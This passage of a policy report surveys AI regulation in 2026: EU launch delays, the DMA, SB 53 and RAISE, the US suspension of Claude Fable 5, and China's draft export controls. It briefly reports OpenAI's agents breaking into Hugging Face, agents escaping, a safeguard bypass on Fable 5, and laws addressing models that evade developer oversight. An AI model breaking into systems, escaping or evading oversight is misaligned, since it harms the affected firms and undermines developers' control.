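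Of 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. These shares come to about 41 and 26 releases, so the paper's total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice when a company held it back in both places. The paper attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as scarce computing power or missing language support.

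These attributions are less certain than the dates. The work has not been formally peer reviewed and describes its attributions as tentative, and companies have a reason to blame regulators for delays caused by their own engineering. Many European policymakers suspect that companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA. The companies say they are being prudent.

Most of the delays did little to keep Europeans from the best models. The EU lacked the top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. Even then, European software developers could use it through its programming interface from the first day. Meta was the least willing to release in Europe, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its models in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

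Delays also became rarer. GovAI found none among the models released to the public in the first five months of 2026, although companies offered several others only to selected organisations.

Since then, the delays have mostly affected assistants, which act for the user and need access to email, calendars and other apps. Marketplace, an American radio programme, reported in October 2026 that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU.

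OpenAI's dots are assistants that take on continuing tasks, such as monitoring a website or booking a table. OpenAI launched them in late September and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland a little over two months later, on 2 December (announcement quoted in らぼまる, *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも*, 2026). An associated payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, is still available only in the United States. Faisal (*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, 2026) reported that European consumers still could not use Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, or Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview from October.

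Apple's delay has lasted longer. In June it announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, and it gave no release date. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a German report on the test versions of iOS 27.3, found the block still in place, although Europeans had been able to use the assistant on Macs since September. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* says Europeans would also get it on the Apple Watch, but this appears to be a mistake, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI.

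### Which law caused the delays

What companies withheld, where and from which devices, suggests that they were responding mostly to laws other than the AI Act, though news reports often blame the Act or "EU regulation" for all of this.

GovAI identifies data-protection law as the main regulatory barrier, particularly where companies trained on personal data, and finds that it affected images, audio and video more than text. In June 2024, for example, Meta said it could not bring upgrades of its Llama-based assistant to Europe for the time being. Meta blamed the GDPR and requests from the Irish regulator, which hindered training on public Facebook and Instagram posts (Taylor Wessing, 2024).

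The UK has similar data-protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, the EU could shorten many delays by answering companies faster, without changing what the law requires.

Apple attributes the delay of Siri AI in the EU to a competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rival services the same access to certain functions as their own services have. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, regulators accepted none of the company's proposals for providing this access safely. Apple had offered an intermediary program that would control what other assistants could do on a phone, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri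 AI και τον DMA* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, replied that nothing in the DMA forbids Apple from launching new products and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution.

Both sides can be right, since Apple is allowed to launch Siri AI only if it also opens the iPhone to competitors, and it prefers not to on the Commission's terms. The AI Act cannot be the reason, because it applies equally to assistants on the Mac and the iPhone. The DMA's rules differ between the devices, because the Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under that law but not the Mac's.

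This also bears out one of Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecasts. They expected much of the DMA to have little de facto effect abroad, because companies could vary their behavior by region at low cost and had a lot to gain from it. Apple has kept the European restriction in Europe. It also held back the new features in China while it worked through the rules there, and a filing for Apple Intelligence later went through.

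Google has so far gone to court over the same law instead of withdrawing a product. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered it to give rival AI services access to 11 functions of its Android phone system. According to Bologa's *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (2026), six of them, including the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any outside app, while Google may require certification for the other five. Google has appealed and asked the court for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). If the order stands, OpenAI's assistant could get deeper access to Android phones in France than in the United States. Competition law can make Europe more attractive to one AI company while deterring another.

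GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had caused any delay. But the Act's duties for models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

The evidence since August is inconclusive. OpenAI launched dots late in the EU, but it also delayed the launch in the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply. Data protection is a likelier cause than the Act's new enforcement powers, or OpenAI may treat Europe as one region when it plans a launch. Some limits on access are not legal. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI had no EU data zone for GPT-6 Astra, so European buyers who need their data to stay in the EU could not use the model.

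A delayed launch does not necessarily harm consumers. According to TechRepublic, Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that companies should make their products comply before launch and that legislation should not be adjusted to suit new features. Two months spent checking an assistant that can read all of someone's messages may be worthwhile, but Europeans gain nothing if the company spends that time waiting for a regulator to answer a letter.

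### Licences that exclude Europeans

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off a feature by country, but it can refuse to license the model to users in particular countries. Meta did this with the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in September 2024, and with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its terms withhold the licence for multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. This excludes them from every Llama 4 model, since all are multimodal.

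Llama 4's terms still allow Europeans to use products that contain the model. The terms bar a software firm in Berlin from building a tutoring app on it, but a firm in Boston can build one and sell it to schools in Berlin. The restriction burdens only European developers, and European users are no better protected.

It also doesn't clearly free Meta from the AI Act. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a developer can avoid being the provider in the EU if it clearly and unequivocally excludes the use of its model there, including inside other companies' products. The company that brings the model into the EU then becomes the provider. Meta's terms allow other companies' products containing Llama 4 to be used in the EU, so Meta probably remains responsible for the model when someone in Berlin uses the Boston firm's app. Tencent, a Chinese company, went further with several of its Hunyuan models,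 whose licences do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

Licence clauses that exclude European users only stop people who respect licences. Anyone who downloads the weights can repost them on another site under a different name, and the copy works just as well in Europe. The European firms that obey the exclusion are reputable ones, which regulators had the least reason to worry about.

### What the law can ask once the weights are public

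On the Artificial Analysis index of September 2026, the strongest open-weight models trailed the best closed models by at most 11 points. Index points do not convert neatly into time, but Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. If a rule delays a closed model's launch in Europe by three months, Europeans may therefore be able to use a comparable open-weight model instead, without the filters and monitoring that a closed provider runs on its servers.

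Z.AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, was among the strongest Chinese open-weight models of its time. The company reported that the model had 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts the compute for this training at 6 × (4×10^10) × (2.85×10^13), or about 6.8×10^24 FLOP. That is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although later training also counts towards the total. Z.AI published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

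The original provider has duties from the moment it publishes the model. If the total stayed below the threshold, Z.AI qualifies for the open-source exemption and has to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk. But a recall would not affect copies that people have already downloaded, so nearly every useful legal requirement for an open-weight provider has to be met before release. China's proposed limits on exporting weights would also apply at that point.

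Publishing a model's weights, even outside the EU, can reduce the security that the EU expects of other companies. The Code of Practice exempts a signatory's model from its security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model. This is logical, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one he can download for free.

The Commission's Guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the *host*, such as Hugging Face. Under the Digital Services Act, the host must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows of such content and leaves it up. A regulator could argue that weights published in breach of the AI Act are illegal content, much as Berlin's data-protection commissioner argued about DeepSeek's app. If Hugging Face agreed, it could block the files for European visitors, but they would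 still find them on ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba.

Someone who modifies GLM-5 would normally become the provider of a new model only after using about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute and far more than a small firm could afford. A programmer who only removes the safeguards will therefore normally have no duties as a model provider. If he sells an app built on the modified model, the Act's rules on finished systems apply to the app.

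The law is easiest to enforce against ordinary *users*, because they are in Europe. A hospital in Lyon that runs GLM-5 on its own servers must obey French and EU law on patient data, and from December 2027 it will have further duties if it uses the model for a purpose that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Because no data needs to leave the building, the hospital avoids one objection that Berlin raised against DeepSeek's app. The law is harder to enforce against a fraudster who runs the same weights on a rented server outside Europe. He has no account that Z.AI could close, and Z.AI keeps no record of his requests, so the police have to find him by other means.

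## Control by the developer's home state, and agreements between states

A developer's *home state* is the state where it has its seat, staff and main assets. For most frontier developers, this is the United States or China. American officials with a warrant can search an office in San Francisco, but the European Commission cannot.

A developer's home state can regulate training, internal use and the publication of weights without waiting for a sale, because it has authority over the company's people and property whatever they are doing. Its courts can question engineers under oath and collect fines from the company's bank accounts. It can also act before release, while a dangerous model is still only on servers that the company controls.

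A company that moves abroad may still be under its home state's control. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds, and the companies had to reverse it (ChinaTalk, 2026).

But the home state also has the most to lose from strict rules. It taxes the company's profits, and its armed forces may want the models, while much of the harm may fall on other countries. Suppose a safeguard costs an American developer $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of expected harm, four-fifths of it abroad. The world gains $200 million. But if the United States counts only its own costs and benefits, it pays $100 million to avoid $60 million of harm, so it has no reason to require the safeguard.

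Governments' priorities change. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, although the government's authority over the companies had not changed.

### What California and New York require

The most detailed American rules for frontier developers come from individual states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

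A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased weights. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments for that model.

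SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if the model uses it against its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 may not have required the company to report the break-in.

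The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 11 days of sales. SB 53 also sets no level of acceptable risk, so a developer can comply with the law by writing a lax framework and following it. The Act does protect employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer in San Francisco who knows that a published assessment is false can therefore report it locally, with some protection if the company finds out.

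New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may be more useful than the higher fines, because its staff can compare different companies' reports and ask questions before anything goes wrong. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

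Neither California nor New York requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. A developer that publishes the required documents can release its model even if state officials find them unconvincing.

### How Washington suspended Claude Fable 5

The US government has used export controls, rather than an AI safety law, to stop the sale of a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

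American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why the directive covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Brazil.

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around those safeguards, which would give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government had singled out one company for a problem common to the industry, though Fable's weakness mattered more if the abilities behind its safeguards were greater than those of other public models.

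Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including those of future models.

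The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The US government had two models switched off worldwide on the day its letter arrived, and it also obtained promises about models that Anthropic had not yet released. No foreign regulator could have done this so quickly. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months just to test a Mythos model.

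But the government used this power without a published test. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so other developers could not tell from it how to avoid the same order. SB 53's duties, by contrast, are public and predictable, but they do not let California stop a launch.

Foreign customers had no part in the decision. The bank in Brazil lost the model because of a dispute between an American company and the US government, and regained access on terms those two agreed on. The directive was meant to keep a capability away from foreigners, and any safety benefit to the bank was incidental.

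Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic cut off its American customers along with everyone else, so the ban also hurt the United States. A company that checked nationality could obey the next directive by cutting off only foreigners, and the US government would have less reason to lift it.

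### The White House accord and the November elections

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord covers most American frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

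Hiring an external auditor would go beyond SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. The accord's weakness is that a company can drop the auditor when the findings become inconvenient. Under SB 53, the company would at least have to follow its published framework or explain publicly why it had changed the framework.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the win, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress first meets in January 2027, so the result had not changed any law by early December. Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A federal law could also override the state laws, as several developers have urged, instead of strengthening them.

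### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement 48). Twenty-three concern AI. China would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The catalogue dates from 2001, and its recent additions have mostly concerned materials such as rare earths and magnets.

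For large models, the draft restricts the export of core technology, which means the weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, architecture and methods of training or running the model efficiently. A model falls under this restriction if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
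- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The last test is very broad. According to ChinaTalk's detailed analysis of the draft, the rankings can concern overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls, safety or training efficiency, among other things, so a model could need an export licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and the rankings often disagree.

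Other controls in the draft depend on the training data or the use. China would ban the export of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". A model trained on important data would be exempt from the restriction if that data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met several conditions, for example that the model does not reproduce the data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ban would cover technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, while tools that help find security flaws, which are useful to defenders as well as attackers, would need a licence.

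*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the 2-trillion-parameter test as applying to models trained on important data. But both law firms list the size test separately from the data rules. On their reading, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs a licence even if its developer trained it only on public web pages.

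### What counts as an export

A model can serve customers abroad without leaving the servers it runs on, so China's Commerce Ministry had to decide which forms of foreign business are exports. The ministry told reporters that this depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How people abroad get the use of a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
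| Through a programming interface, app or website | Not a technology export |
| In a light version on a phone or other device | Not a technology export |
| From servers that the Chinese provider owns abroad | Export, but automatic licence available |
| By running weights that the provider supplies to them | Export that needs a licence |
| By downloading weights that the provider newly publishes | Export, but automatic licence available |
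| By using weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies that a customer who gets the complete weights has received the technology, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property. It also warns that a supplier cannot avoid the rules merely by calling a large model "light".

China's draft would not restrict foreigners' use of a model through its developer's service, which is the kind of access Washington stopped in June. Foreigners who used Fable 5 sent their questions to Anthropic's service and never received the model's weights. The draft would let a bank in Brazil use Alibaba's most capable model in the same way without a licence, but would require one before Alibaba gave the bank the weights to run on its own machines.

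The ministry says that the automatic licence for open-source releases could let these exports go ahead more or less as soon as the company files. If officials keep to that, China would learn of every major open-weight release without stopping any. If they began to refuse licences, they could block a model just before its release, which is the last chance to do so because nobody can recall published weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the easier procedures will depend on the final text of the rules.

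ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for weights that are already public gives a developer with a model above one of the thresholds a reason to publish its weights before the rules become final. A government worried about dangerous releases would want the opposite.

### Registration now, licences later

Companies already have to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a Chinese company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. Each exporter must judge for itself whether it has to register.

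Registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and believes Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. Within a week, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). This is the government's own account of two successes, but it suggests that officials were not using registration to block releases.

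The licensing rules appear not to have taken effect. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

The ministry says the controls will keep AI safe, controllable and under human control. Some of the draft fits that aim, particularly the ban on exporting tools that write malicious code. But the rules on large models control where a model goes rather than how safe it is. The conditions described so far do not require a developer to test whether its model can help build a weapon, or to fix one that can. Such a model could operate inside China, or serve foreigners through an app, without an export licence.

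*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper Global Times, defends the controls as a sovereign right and a routine revision aimed at no particular country. ChinaTalk sees the catalogue as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use as leverage. Both descriptions can be true, since a measure can treat all countries alike on paper and still give the government that issued it bargaining power.

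### Which models the thresholds catch

California's law and China's draft use a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. This difference determines which developers have duties, as estimates for some models show. Epoch AI published the Grok 4 estimate in 2025 and also made the estimate for the largest Chinese models, as reported by ChinaTalk.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
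|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 6.8×10^24 | No | No |
| Largest Chinese models, October 2026 | About 2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A California company that used 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train a model would face the EU's heaviest duties, including adversarial testing, but none under California's SB 53. This difference matters less for the newest American models, which are probably above both laws' compute thresholds, although most of their developers do not publish how much compute they used.

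By 20 October, no released Chinese model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to ChinaTalk. When the ministry proposed its tests, the compute test therefore covered no released Chinese models, but the parameter test covered four released since mid-2024, each with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.AI had released no models that large, but their next ones may well be.

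The last of those four names shows why China chose a second measure. By the usual convention, it describes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Only the active parameters count towards training compute, so the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5×10^10) ≈ 1.75×10^14

That is 175 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Z.AI used for GLM-5. A developer short of computing power is unlikely to train on close to that many, so a compute threshold alone would not cover the kind of model Chinese companies build. The EU's lower threshold would apply to this model at 17.5 trillion tokens.

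However, parameter counts are easy to manipulate, since a developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little. Alibaba seems to be choosing larger models instead. In September it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. The top-ten test would catch a smaller model that performed unusually well, but a developer cannot know in advance where its model will rank.

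### What agreements between states could add

In late 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Brussels hopes that the midterm elections have weakened Trump enough to make an agreement more likely, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to work with Congress but expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

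The elections may help the EU less than it hopes. Under the American constitution, the president negotiates treaties. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, but it cannot conclude a treaty that the president does not want. Congress could instead pass a law imposing duties that match the EU's, but Trump could veto it.

The United States and China have begun their own talks. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November. The two governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers, so even a modest agreement between them could affect more models than a detailed agreement among other states.

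Incident data is probably the easiest to share. Virkkunen says that AI incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, yet each authority sees only what companies must report to it. If an American company's AI agent broke into a German firm's systems, regulators in Brussels might receive a report while those in Sacramento received none. If regulators pooled their reports, they could notice that two companies' agents had escaped in the same way and warn a third company. OpenAI's models interacted with the RubyGems software service in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and promptly sharing a report might have alerted other developers. States would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to keep details of unfixed flaws from attackers.

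A home state can also help foreign evaluators get access to models. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before OpenAI released the full o1 model. The tests depended on the companies' consent, but they show that British officials can learn about an American model before its release even if they have no power to demand the information. In the same year, the two institutes joined a network to develop common testing methods. Its members include the EU, Japan, Canada and Kenya, but not China.

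Anthropic has offered to host outside evaluators permanently. Constantin reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and could publish their findings. They could see an internal model that the AI Office may never hear about. Anthropic could withdraw this offer, but an agreement between states could prevent that if the American government made access a legal duty and let foreign regulators see the results.

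An agreement to impose the same duties on developers would be harder to reach but more valuable. If the United States and China required the same tests as the EU, a developer could not avoid them by withholding its model from the EU. Developers could also submit one set of results to every regulator, which would save them money and give them a reason to support the agreement. Currently, even the thresholds that trigger these duties differ by a factor of ten.

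According to Uuk, Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three civil-society groups have asked the EU in an open letter to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks and finance ministries monitor risks to the financial system. That board can recommend common standards, but its members decide whether to put them into law. A similar body for AI could collect incident reports and draft common duties for developers, but it could bind OpenAI or DeepSeek only if their home states agreed.

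China's Commerce Ministry promises easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, including joint work on rules. Membership might give a country such as Brazil better access to Chinese models, but whether those models would be safer depends on the rules the members write.

### Whether aligned national rules would be enough

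The world arguably does not need a treaty or an international regulator for AI. Only a few states are home to frontier developers, and a few large markets provide most of their revenue. If the United States, China and the EU each required similar tests, incident reports and protection of model weights, a developer would have nowhere worthwhile to move. A small country would benefit from those rules without having to enforce them.

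Aircraft safety regulation relies partly on agreements between states. American and European authorities each certify aircraft under their own laws, and under a 2011 agreement they accept much of each other's work. International standards exist, but no international body certifies aircraft.

Governments have aligned some of their rules without negotiation, but they can use the same threshold for different purposes. The figure of 10^26 appeared in Biden's order, then in California's law and now in China's draft, and the Chinese ministry says it took international practice into account. California uses the figure to decide who must assess catastrophic risks, while China would use it to decide whose weights need an export licence.

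The argument against relying on alignment is that the home states are competitors. When Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5, he said that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A government with this aim will hesitate to accept any duty that might slow its own companies unless it is sure that the other side is slowing down too. This is hard to verify because the models that matter most to the competition may be running inside a company in the other country, with no customers and no public evidence that they exist.

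Competition is a stronger objection to some duties than to others. Protecting model weights against theft helps a country compete, and reporting incidents takes little effort. Even a compulsory four-week test before each release would delay a developer by only four weeks, and the delay would not grow with each new model as long as research continued during the test. A developer with a three-month lead, roughly what closed models had over open-weight ones in late 2025, would still be ahead after the delay.

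A limit on the pace of research is different, because a small reduction in speed adds up over the years. Dario Amodei wants the industry to accept such a limit, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked in July for a way to set the pace, as Constantin notes. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the United States and China share an interest in preventing this, since their banks and hospitals use the same internet.

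Rivals have made limited agreements of this sort before. In 1972, during a thaw in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how their warships should behave near each other and how their navies should report accidents. It did not require either side to give up ships. A channel for AI incidents would require about as much trust, but a shared limit on training would require far more, because each government would have to let the other check what its companies were doing in their data centres.
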